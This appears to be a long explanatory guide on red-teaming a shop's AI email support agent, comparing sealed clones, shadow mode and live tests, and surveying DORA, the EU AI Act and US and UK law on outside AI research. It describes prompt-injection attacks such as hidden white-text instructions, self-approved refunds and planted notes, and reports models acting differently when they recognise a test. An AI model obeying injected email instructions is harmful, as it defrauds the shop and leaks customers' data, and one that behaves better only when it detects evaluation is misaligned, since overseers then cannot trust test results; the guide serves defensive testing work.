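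A second copy is a weak check on the first. When Zhan and colleagues added another simulator, its results never differed from the original's on any case both covered, and only physical measurements revealed the errors they shared. Likewise, two clones the shop builds from the same inventory will both lack whatever the inventory left out.

### When the model recognises a test

Even a clone whose filters and data exactly match the live system's may give misleading results if something in the clone lets the model recognize the test, because the model may then behave differently than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

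Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They compared ordinary ChatGPT conversations with existing evaluations, including programming tasks, mathematics questions and tests for deceptive behaviour.

| Measure | In existing evaluations | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
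| The model's written reasoning states that it is being evaluated | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's written reasoning deals with how its work will be checked | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The near-perfect scores in the first row come from a separate copy that had the whole transcript and was asked a direct question, so they show that the evaluations are easy to recognise, but not that the model recognised them during the run. The copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The other two rows are better evidence about the model during the run, but they count only what it wrote down. In the tests of alignment, the researchers' monitors also judged more often that this kind of reasoning had affected the model's decisions.

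If the model is more careful when it recognises a test, the clone looks safer than the live agent. But a plainly artificial test could also bring out behaviour that the model would avoid with real customers. In the hacking incidents of 2026, models kept attacking real systems that they took for simulated ones. Williams and colleagues did not measure how awareness of being tested changes the success of prompt injections, so the shop cannot assume that the clone will look either safer or less safe than the live agent.

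It can remove the obvious signs, such as the clone's ".example" addresses, which mark every customer as invented. A sealed clone would be better off using a few ordinary-looking domain names that the shop has registered, so that any email that escapes arrives at the shop. The team can then copy the method from OpenAI's test of imitated tools by giving a model pairs of transcripts, one from the clone and one from the live agent, and asking which is real. The live transcripts can be of staff asking about their own orders, which keeps customers' emails out of the test. If the model picks correctly about half the time, few signs remain that this model can use.

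### Tests built from past conversations

Another way to make a test look real is to build it from real users' conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model counts how often the replies contain forbidden content or misconduct such as deceiving the user. The resulting rate is a forecast that OpenAI can compare with the actual rate after release.

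The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures of evaluation awareness. When a type of misconduct became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

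Its worst forecast was for a habit in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations in the test setup. The model and the conversations were now the right ones, so any remaining gap had to come from the setup, and most of the large errors did. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

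This suggests that, when building a clone, small technical mismatches can matter more than slightly outdated conversations. The study is weaker evidence about prompt injection, because it left out all conversations with attached files, a common route for indirect injection, and replayed only one reply at a time. An attack that appears once in ten million conversations would also probably be missing from a sample of one million. The shop could adapt the method by taking last month's emails, inserting a payload into some of them and letting the clone answer. The test would then have both messy data and a convincing setting.

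It would also turn customers' private messages into test material. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow the company to improve its models with their data. It excluded temporary chats and business accounts, removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. These limits are sensible, but removing a name does not always hide who someone is, as with the customer who bought the cello bow. Somebody who wrote to the shop about a late parcel has also probably never agreed to let it use their message for testing.

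Public data can partly replace private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had explicitly agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. No public collection of the shop's emails exists, but the shop could ask some customers for permission to use theirs, or have staff write messages after reading real ones. Staff-written emails would be less varied but would avoid most of the privacy problem.

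### Checking the shop's clone against the original

The most direct way to test whether the clone resembles the live agent is to send both the same emails and compare what they do. Because the live agent receives these emails too, they have to be harmless even when the adversarial prompts in them succeed.

The team writes 200 ordinary questions about orders that staff have placed and sends them from staff mailboxes. Each email contains an instruction in white text to end the reply with the word "marigold". If the support agent adds the word, it has followed a hidden instruction, but the only consequence is an odd word in an email to a colleague. The team sends the same 200 emails to the clone, which has matching order records. Afterwards, the team searches the live agent's notes for the word and deletes any entry that contains it.

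| System | Replies with "marigold" | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, first attempt | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Live agent | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Clone, after a correction | 11 of 200 | 5.5% |

In the first comparison the rates differ by 7 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain that, the team calculates the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n emails:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

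The standard error here is about 2.8 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval for the difference of 1.6 to 12.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so the clone probably obeys hidden text more often than the live agent.

The team compares the text that each system passed to its model and finds that the results differed because the clone's emails never went through the mail provider, which strips some hidden text. The team then sends the test emails to a spare account with the same provider and copies the processed versions into the clone, which stays sealed. The clone's rate falls to 5.5%.

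The provider's filter affects only hidden text, so an attack in visible text would reach the live agent unchanged. Multiplying all the clone's results by 5/12 would have been easier than changing the clone, but it would have made such an attack look less than half as dangerous as it is.

The new difference is only half a point, but its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +5 points, which is too wide to show that the systems agree. The clone's true rate could be close to zero or nearly double the live rate of 5%. To narrow the interval to one point either way, the team would need about 3,650 emails on each system, as many as the shop receives in nine days. The team should decide beforehand how large a gap would change its conclusions, because with a small sample the two systems will nearly always seem to agree.

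A close match would show that emails of this kind reach the model in much the same form on both systems and that the two agents respond to them similarly, at least in the week of the test. It would not show that a refund attack works equally often on both. Adding the word "marigold" to a reply doesn't use the refund tool, so the test would miss a mistake in the mock version of that tool. The team also can't infer the refund rate from the marigold rate, because an agent that adds a stray word to a reply may still refuse to pay out money. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing someone an authentication code.

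Two faults can also cancel each other out. In the forecasts by Williams and colleagues, errors from the test setup and errors from outdated conversations sometimes went in opposite directions. For the shop, a missing filter might raise the clone's rate while overly tidy emails lower it, so that the totals match. The team can check for this by comparing the results separately for, say, short emails and long threads. If the clone obeys more often than the live system on short emails and less often on long threads, the matching totals are a coincidence, and the clone will understate the risk of an attack that uses only long threads.

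## When is testing on the live system justified, and how is it run?

The marigold comparison already sends adversarial prompts to the live agent, but those prompts do no harm when they work. A refund attack or an attempt to extract an address could do harm, so the shop needs a good reason to try either on the agent that serves its customers.

### The case for attacking the real system

A clone contains only what its builders knew about. Suppose refunds above €100 need a manager's approval, which the payment provider requests by emailing the shop's inbox and the manager gives by replying "yes". The agent also reads and answers mail in that inbox, so an injected instruction could make it request a large refund and then approve it. Nobody listed this arrangement in the inventory, so the clone's mock refund tool only returns "awaiting approval". Thousands of tests on the clone could miss a problem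 that a single email to the live agent would expose.

A clone also can't test the shop's staff. Its alerts go to the test team, so its results don't show whether the employee on duty on a Sunday evening notices an alert, believes it and knows how to revoke the agent's keys. A shop whose agent sometimes obeys payloads but whose staff react within two minutes may lose less than a shop with a more resistant agent and nobody watching it.

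Criminals will attack the live agent whether or not the shop tests it, and they won't stop after the first success. A live test is therefore worth running if the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than the cost of staff time and the damage the test is likely to cause. As a rough example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the live system has a serious weakness that the clone lacks and that a live test would find. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that an attacker would otherwise exploit it, costing the shop €200,000. The test then prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × €200,000, or €2,000. With the same probabilities, the expected benefit is €5 million for a bank that could lose €500 million through the same kind of weakness.

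These numbers are invented, and the first is hard to estimate. The calculation also treats a customer's lost privacy as one more cost to the shop, although the customer has no say in the decision.

### What the EU requires of large financial firms

The clearest precedent for live testing is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial firms must prepare for computer failures and attacks. Article 26 (EUR-Lex) requires certain firms to run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. In these tests, specialists study who is likely to attack the firm and then try to break in by similar means. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and target the live production systems that support them.

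DORA doesn't require most firms to test on live systems. Its ordinary testing programme includes scans, code reviews and conventional penetration tests, which firms don't have to run on live systems. Supervisors decide which firms also need the live test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, names systemically important banks and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, among others. A supervisor can still exempt a firm if the firm's risks don't justify the test.

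The regulation gives two reasons for testing this way. A live test covers the firm's people, processes and technology together, while conventional penetration tests often examine only one system. The test also has to be secret, because security staff who know about it are likely to be more alert than usual. Only a small control team inside the firm, its management, the outside specialists and the supervisor know about it.

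The European Commission acknowledges that such tests can cause outages, crash critical systems, and lose, alter or disclose data. Its safeguards are correspondingly heavy:

- The control team assesses the risks before the test and reviews the possible impacts throughout. The assessment has to cover harm to third parties and the possibility that the firm won't fully restore its systems.
- The supervisor approves the scope and the attack plan, and can block the choice of testers.
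- External testers need insurance against their own misconduct and negligence. Their team must normally include a manager with at least five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each.
- The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly progress reports. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens data or services.
- Testers may not deliberately interrupt critical functions, attack systems outside the agreed scope or make uncontrolled changes to data.

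The firm remains fully responsible for the effects of the test, even after the supervisor certifies that it followed the rules.

DORA is good evidence that lawmakers consider live testing worth the risk for firms whose failure could damage the financial system, but weaker evidence that the tests are safe. Its detailed rules draw on experience with TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework, but they give no figures on how often TIBER-EU tests disrupted a service or exposed data.

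### Where the two sides disagree

There are also good reasons to avoid attacking production, as Microsoft advises when it recommends a separate environment for its red-teaming tool. Most questions about adversarial prompts don't require a live system. Companies also misjudge their own safeguards. Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that their test environment had no internet access, and a shop could be just as wrong about the limits on a live test.

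The ban on uncontrolled changes to data is difficult to follow when the target is an agent, a problem that DORA's rules do not address. A human tester who breaks into a bank's server can stop before touching anything, but one who sends the late-parcel email leaves the next step to the model, which may refund the wrong order or write a note that affects other customers. The surrounding software therefore has to limit what the agent can do.

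The two positions overlap. A sensible supporter of live testing would still try every attack in a clone first, and a sensible opponent would accept the marigold emails. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide recommends that the first red-teaming normally take place before release, but it does not forbid live tests afterwards. The two sides disagree about the small risk that remains after all the precautions, and whether a company may impose it on people who haven't agreed to it.

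The EU considers live testing justified for large banks, partly because a successful attack on a major bank could hurt many people beyond its own customers. A shop can't make that argument, so it can justify a live test only if tests on the clone have left an important question unanswered and the live test can answer it without exposing real customers to the attack. Several intermediate forms of testing make this possible.

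### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an agent works on real inputs while the software around it blocks its actions. The shop could run a second instance of its agent and send it a copy of each incoming email. The live agent would answer the customer as usual. The shadow agent would look up the order, write a reply and perhaps attempt a refund, but the software would record these actions without sending the reply or issuing the refund. The red team would add payloads only to the shadow agent's copies, so the live agent would never read them.

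This tests the attack against data that is hard to invent, such as long email threads, old orders and months of accumulated notes. But if the software blocks a refund issued by the shadow agent, and the agent then checks the order, the real database will show no refund and the agent may try again. The software therefore has to store the shadow agent's changes in a separate layer and check that layer before the real database. The shadow agent also needs its own copy of the notes, or its entries will reach the live agent.

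An agent with read-only access can still leak a customer's postcode by opening a web page whose URL contains it. The team should therefore block outgoing connections in shadow mode, as it does in the clone.

The method has two limits that better software won't remove. First, it can't test long conversations. The customer replies to what the live agent wrote, which may differ greatly from the shadow agent's answer, so an attack that develops over several emails must be tested on a clone. Second, the test uses real customers' data. An agent that obeys a payload may copy a customer's address into the test log, where the red team can read it. The shop can limit this risk by using emails only from customers who have given permission and by having a program report whether an attack worked without showing the text to a tester. It should also ask a lawyer whether data protection law permits the test.

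### Test accounts and limited permissions

Shadow mode leaves out the payment provider, outgoing mail and staff. To include them in a test, the shop can attack its live agent through its employees' accounts.

Testing for leaks between customers requires two such accounts. The team can place an order from each and put a canary string in the second customer's gift message. It then emails the agent from the first account and tries to obtain the second customer's order. If the canary appears in the reply, the agent has leaked one customer's data to another, but both customers are employees who agreed to take part.

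The agent could still open a real customer's record by mistake. To prevent this, the software can handle emails from test accounts with a separate database key that opens only those accounts' records. The software must choose the key based on the sender's account before the model reads the email, because a payload could influence any choice left to the model.

The partition also hides some weaknesses. A test with the restricted key won't reveal whether the agent's normal key can open ten years of archived orders. The team can check this by reading the normal key's permissions, without attacking anything.

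The shop can limit the agent's other tools in the same way. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes permissions restricted to what a task needs among an agent's basic components, along with hooks for undoing its actions. During a live test, the shop could give the refund tool a limit of €1 and let it pay only employees' cards. It could make the notes read-only, since they affect every customer. Each restriction makes the test less like a real attack, so the team should not restrict the parts it wants to learn about. If it wants to know whether the payment provider stops suspicious refunds, for example, the refund tool has to send the provider a real request.

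### Proving a weakness without using it

A successful attack can provide more proof than the test needs. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells red teams to decide beforehand whether to point out that an attack is possible, provide evidence of how likely it is to succeed, or confirm that it works. The shop can choose a different level of proof for each attack.

For deleting orders, the lowest level is enough. If the agent's key allows deletion and its job doesn't require it, the shop should remove the permission, and a live test would only add risk. For data theft, the team can have the software hold every reply to a test account after the outgoing filter has checked it. If a held reply contains the canary, the attack has passed every defence the shop controls, but no data has left. For the refund approval problem, the team may have to let a real €1 refund go through, because the payment provider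 runs part of the process. The team would temporarily lower the approval limit so that even €1 needed a manager's approval.

A harmless substitute, such as the marigold instruction, proves less about the model than the harmful payload would. Testers can therefore use the clone to measure how often the model obeys the harmful payload, and the live system to check whether anything between the inbox and the payment provider would stop it.

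### How few attempts are enough?

Measuring an attack success rate takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, which is reason enough to do it in the clone. Checking that an attack also works on the live system takes far fewer. If a payload succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

That is five attempts for a payload that works half the time in the clone, 14 for one that works 20% of the time and 59 for one that works 5% of the time. The team should therefore use its most reliable payload on the live system, send the emails one at a time and stop after the first success, so that the test causes at most one real refund. If all five attempts with the 50% payload fail, the live system is probably less vulnerable than the clone, and the team can look for the cause in the logs.

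A few tests are less useful for checking the staff. Suppose the team sends five suspicious emails on different days and somebody responds properly to each. If the true rate of proper responses were 55%, all five would still get one about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The result rules out a very poor response rate but doesn't show that staff catch nearly everything. But even one missed alert shows the shop something it needs to fix.

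### Before the test

The test needs written approval from someone who can accept its consequences for the business, in this case the shop's owner. The approval should list the attacks, the accounts and tools they may touch, the dates, the worst damage the team expects and who will deal with it. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends agreeing on the expected damage, the conditions for continuing or stopping, and the steps for repairing any failure. If an outside firm runs the test, the contract should also cover security measures, a ban on subcontracting and liability.

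The guide also tells teams to notify the organisations whose systems an attack might affect, and to follow the terms of outside services. For the shop, these are the model, mail and payment providers. Telling all staff would spoil a test of their reactions, which is why security staff are not told about tests under DORA. The shop can give notice and still test reactions by informing everyone who might have to repair the damage and leaving out only the people whose response it wants to measure. Two managers who know about the test and are always reachable could serve as its control team.

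To distinguish test emails from real attacks, the testers can record the unique message ID of each email before they send it and give the list to the control team. This is safer than labelling the emails, because a label might reach the model and change its behaviour. When an employee reports a suspicious email, the control team checks the list and answers within minutes. If the ID isn't on the list, everybody treats the email as a real attack.

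The team also agrees on conditions for stopping. For the shop, they might look like this:

| What the control team sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| The canary appears in a held reply | Records the success and ends that attack |
| The agent opens a record outside the test accounts | Stops the test, revokes the test key and finds out whose record it was |
| Customers wait 30 minutes longer than usual | Pauses until the queue is back to normal |
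| A suspicious email isn't on the list | Stops the test and responds as to a real attack |
| A control team member can't be reached | Allows no further emails until somebody can |

Finally, the team can write payloads that expire. The European Commission requires testers of financial firms to use "scope and date kill switches", which stop their tools from working on other systems or after the agreed period. The team can limit a payload in a similar way by having it refer only to a test account's order, such as order 90017. If a copy turns up in the search index a month later, it will refer to an order that no longer exists. An agent could apply the instruction to another order, though, so the team still needs to clean up.

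### During the test

The first email should be a harmless question about an order from one of the test accounts. The testers check that the software used the restricted key, held the reply and did not change the notes. They then send one attack at a time and read the log before sending the next. A script that sends all five emails at once could cause several refunds before anybody notices the first.

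If the live filter blocks every payload, the testers can stop trying to get one through and examine the next line of defence instead. DORA's rules allow the control team to help stuck testers do this by giving them information or access. The shop can do it more safely by recording that the filter worked and continuing in the clone, with the payload placed behind the filter.

Staff may discover the test and start to respond. In a bank, if the response escalates, the control team contains it and proposes a way to continue the test in secret. For the shop, continuing is less important. If an employee revokes the agent's keys, the control team has learned that the alarm works and should tell the employee about the test before customers notice the interruption. It should step in earlier if staff are about to call the police or warn customers about a data breach.

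The testers should also report a dangerous weakness immediately. If the first email shows that the agent can approve its own refunds, the shop has to block this the same day, even if that delays the other test attacks.

### After the test

The team has to remove the traces of the test individually, because restoring a snapshot of the live system would also erase every order and email customers have sent since the snapshot.

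This is much easier if the software tags each stored entry with the ID of the email that produced it. The team can then delete those entries from the notes, the search index, the stored answers and any data set aside for training. Searching only for the canary would miss a note in which the agent paraphrased the attack. Tags can also fail, such as when the agent merges a test note into an older one, which is another reason to keep the notes read-only during the test. To check the result, the team sends a harmless question about a late parcel and confirms that the complete text the software passes to the model contains no part of a payload.

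Backups made during the test still contain the payloads, so if the shop restores one, the attack comes back. The European Commission requires procedures for this in financial tests. The shop can keep the list of message IDs with its backups so that somebody can repeat the deletions after a restore.

The Japan AI Safety Institute also says that once the attacks end, the team should notify the people responsible for the surrounding systems and ask them to close the temporary accounts and restore any defences they relaxed. The shop should also lift the test's refund limit, replace any key that appeared in the agent's output and delete the data the testers collected. If the test exposed a real customer's details, the shop may have to report a data breach.

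Staff who didn't know about the test should hear about it soon afterwards. At a bank, the testers and defenders replay the attack together within ten weeks. The shop could do this in an hour by going through the log with the employees who saw the alerts and asking how they interpreted them. If staff feel the test was a trap, they may be slower to report the next suspicious email.

### Do the EU's rules on real-world AI testing apply?

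The EU AI Act's rules for testing AI under real conditions serve a different purpose from DORA's. They allow companies to test high-risk systems on real people before release. High-risk systems include those listed in Annex III of the Act because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants.

Article 60 requires a testing plan approved by the national market surveillance authority, the regulator responsible for such products. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires informed consent, so participants have to know what the test is for and that they can leave at any time. Some law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent rule.

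The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system's release, but not tests in real-world conditions, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer can therefore attack an unreleased system in a clone without falling under the Act's rules, but would fall under them by trying the system on real job applicants.

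The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that companies could previously run real-world tests outside official test programmes only if their system was high-risk because of its purpose. The new *Article 60a* lets member states allow such tests for AI in a further group of regulated products, including cars, trains and aircraft. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new testing provisions. The main duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III will not start until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

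None of these provisions mentions red-teaming as a separate category, but they could apply to an adversarial test. Suppose a company tests whether hidden text in a CV can fool its unreleased screening agent by mixing the doctored CV with those of real applicants. This looks like a real-world test of a high-risk system. The company would need an approved plan and the applicants' consent, and it could not let the agent's ranking decide who gets the job. It could avoid these requirements by inventing the applicants and testing in a clone.

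The shop's test almost certainly falls outside these articles. Answering customers' emails about parcels is not among the high-risk uses, and Article 60 concerns tests before release, but the agent is already in service. Data protection and consumer law still apply. The shop would also benefit from adopting the article's main conditions: the owner approves the plan, the employees behind the test accounts consent, and the team chooses attacks whose effects it can reverse.

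### Which attack belongs where?

The Japan AI Safety Institute allows a team to choose a different environment for each attack. For the shop's agent, the clone is the default. The team moves an attack to shadow mode or a test account only if testing on the clone can't answer the question, and some attacks should not be run at all.

| Attack or question | Where | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the late-parcel email obtain a refund? | Clone | The answer takes hundreds of attempts, and each success would cost money |
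| Can a user talk the agent into writing insults? | Clone | The result depends mainly on the model, prompt and filters, which the clone shares |
| Can an email plant a false rule in the notes? | Clone | The live notes affect every customer |
| Can a payload make the agent delete orders? | Clone | Success could be permanent, and the shop can check the live permission by reading it |
| Does a payload work inside a long, messy email thread? | Shadow mode | Real threads are hard to invent, and the software blocks the agent's actions |
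| Do months of old notes make the agent easier to fool? | Shadow mode | The agent can use a copy of the real notes without changing them |
| Can one customer obtain another's order? | Clone, then test account | Two employees' accounts and a canary show whether the live defences stop the attack |
| Can the agent approve its own refund? | Test account | The weakness involves the real payment provider, and a €1 refund is enough to prove it |
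| Do staff respond to the hidden-text alert? | Test account | The clone's alerts don't reach them, and a few emails are enough |
| Does a public review that addresses any AI assistant work? | Nowhere | Strangers' agents could read it; a private copy in the clone can test the shop's agent |
| Can an email overload the model provider's service? | Nowhere | The provider's other customers would suffer, and its terms may forbid the attempt |

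An attack that the team decides not to run can still happen. According to the guide, red teams should include such scenarios in their report if the risk is high. The shop can often protect itself without a demonstration, for example by limiting the number of model calls per email so that one demanding message can't occupy the agent for hours.

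## Who may test a system that belongs to someone else?

The shop can try a risky attack on its clone because it owns the system and can copy it. A researcher outside the shop can reach the system only through the address that customers write to. She can't copy the order database, restrict the agent's key or restore a snapshot, so she has to test on the live system. The terms of service may forbid the test, and the law may treat it as hacking.

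Companies benefit when outsiders test their systems. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, credit outside researchers with finding many flaws in released models, including jailbreaks in less common languages. They also warn that testers chosen by a company are less independent, since the company can favour people who share its views.

### Terms of service and account bans

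A researcher who wants to test a commercial model usually has to open an account and accept the provider's terms. When Longpre and colleagues compared seven AI companies in early 2024, the leading ones prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, and could close the accounts of users who broke this rule, or sue them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that its image generator produced plagiarised work. Only three of the seven companies appeared to have an appeals process.

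Much of this evidence comes from the group's own experience and informal talks with colleagues. It shows that bans happened but not how often, and the group acknowledges that its sample leaves out people who were too worried to do the research at all. OpenAI was also often lax in its enforcement. But a ban would disrupt the work of a researcher who needs the same account for other projects, so some may choose milder attacks. Others test models such as Meta's Llama, which they can download and run themselves. Testing a private copy protects everyone else but doesn't show how a commercial chatbot behaves behind its own filters.

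If an outsider attacks the shop's agent, the model provider may also flag the shop's account, even though the shop knew nothing about the attack.

### Can a prompt be unauthorised access?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Among other things, it forbids people to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access they have. Any customer may email the shop's agent, but it is disputed whether a customer who sends it an adversarial prompt exceeds that permission.

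In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), the law professor Kilovaty argues that testing someone else's AI system with adversarial prompts can be a crime. He relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court treated access to part of a computer as a gate that is either open or closed to a particular user. In his view, a restriction on a model's output is a closed gate, and deliberately getting around it is unauthorised access. He compares this with SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal. Kilovaty also argues that text a model generates in response to a prompt counts as obtained information, just as a stored record does.

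The comparison is convincing for some attacks and weak for others. If a payload makes the shop's agent reveal another customer's address, the attacker has obtained a record that was off limits to them, as in a SQL injection. But a user who gets the agent to write insults as a pirate captain hasn't gained access to any restricted part of the system. Kilovaty calls the restrictions hard-coded, although a model's refusals come largely from training and sometimes fail. Kerr distinguishes real barriers from speed bumps, and Kilovaty concedes that this distinction is hard to apply to generative AI. In a later article, *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025), he proposes prosecuting only harmful and dangerous injections.

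*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, suggests that many attacks on AI may not require unauthorised access. However, another part of the CFAA forbids causing damage without authorisation, and defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. A false rule in the shop's notes could count as damage, as could a flood of test emails that keeps customers waiting.

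The law is a poor fit for indirect injection, according to Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, because Congress wrote it with people in mind who deliberately enter a system without permission. Someone who hides a payload in a product review never logs in to the victim's computer. The victim's own agent reads the review and acts on it with valid access keys.

Intent is harder to establish when the tester uses an AI agent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says a human who knowingly exploits a flaw to enter another organisation's systems commits a crime, but that the question is more complex when an autonomous agent does so. Another firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), notes that no court has decided how to measure intent in that situation. The firm thinks a prosecutor could argue recklessness against someone who ran a capable hacking model with its safeguards disabled and some internet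 access.

Breaking the terms of service is probably not enough to violate the CFAA, at least in the western states. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for those states, held that a breach of terms alone did not create liability, but that a company acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after being told to stop. A researcher who carries on after a ban is therefore in a weaker position than one who has only broken the terms. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorised or only a technical barrier can. Mondaq reports that the Ninth Circuit is now considering how the law applies to AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

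In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The attacker doesn't have to obtain anything. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that intentionally or recklessly impair a computer. As enacted, the Act has no defence for good-faith research, so a tester in the UK depends on the owner's consent. It is unclear whether consent to email an agent includes consent to attack it.

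### Protection for good-faith research

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* explains. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid any harm, and use the findings mainly to improve security. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so the system's owner can still sue, and states have their own computer crime laws.

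Copyright law can be an obstacle to testing because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years, and one already covers security research. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another to cover "trustworthiness" research on AI, such as tests for biased or sexually explicit output. NTIA, the government agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the request.

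The head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, which section 1201 does not govern. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her recommendations in full.

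The refusal helped researchers in one way. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which is sympathetic to them, points out that the office listed several common methods that do not by themselves violate section 1201: writing jailbreaks and prompt injections, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around request limits. Breaking encryption for research unrelated to security could still be illegal. The clarification also covers only section 1201, so opening a new account after a ban may still be risky under the CFAA, for the reason given in *Power Ventures*.

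The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemptions. It accepted petitions until 24 August 2026, published its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October and is taking comments. Any new exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The 2024 refusal stands until then.

False statements also create a risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that researchers may feed an AI system false information to test its guardrails. Forging Marta Quill's address in an email to the shop would be an example.

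### Security flaws and harmful outputs

Most of these protections are for people who look for security flaws. If the shop's agent reveals an address or pays a refund it shouldn't, it clearly has a security flaw. If it writes insults, or grants refunds more readily to customers with English names, the problem may fall outside the Justice Department's definition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law places tests for discrimination, toxicity, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate images in this gap. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) notes that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for AI safety research.

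The result is odd, because testing for harmful output is often safer for other people than testing for leaks. A researcher who asks a chatbot for insults in her own account sees only the insults, while one who looks for leaks may receive a stranger's address. An important exception is content that is illegal to create, such as some images. Longpre and colleagues warn that producing it can be a crime even for red-teaming.

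### What is a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues treat these two protections separately, because a company that never sues can still close a researcher's account.

In the legal part of a safe harbour, the company promises not to take legal action, to treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, and to waive the terms of service that would forbid it. In the technical part, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for research, to offer an appeal, and to restore accounts it has wrongly closed. The researcher has to stay within the agreed scope, avoid other people's data and report flaws promptly. A company can waive only its own claims, so a safe harbour doesn't prevent a criminal prosecution.

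A researcher's protection depends largely on who judges whether they acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgment, which would have let them withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed them. Longpre and colleagues want researchers to be able to defend their conduct in court instead.

They suggest two ways to decide whose account to protect. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse of the access keys they issue. Alternatively, a company could review suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. The first method would fail if companies chose only a few friendly partners.

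OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

### What current programmes allow

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Adopters promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support the researcher if somebody else sues.

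The table compares this framework with IBM's (2025) safe harbour policy and with Anthropic's disclosure policy as quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

| | Anthropic | IBM | HackerOne's AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tests whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability | Good-faith tests for security flaws | AI systems the adopting company owns or controls |
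| Jailbreaks | Outside the safe harbour in 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues | Covered only if they expose a security flaw | Probably covered, since the framework extends beyond security |
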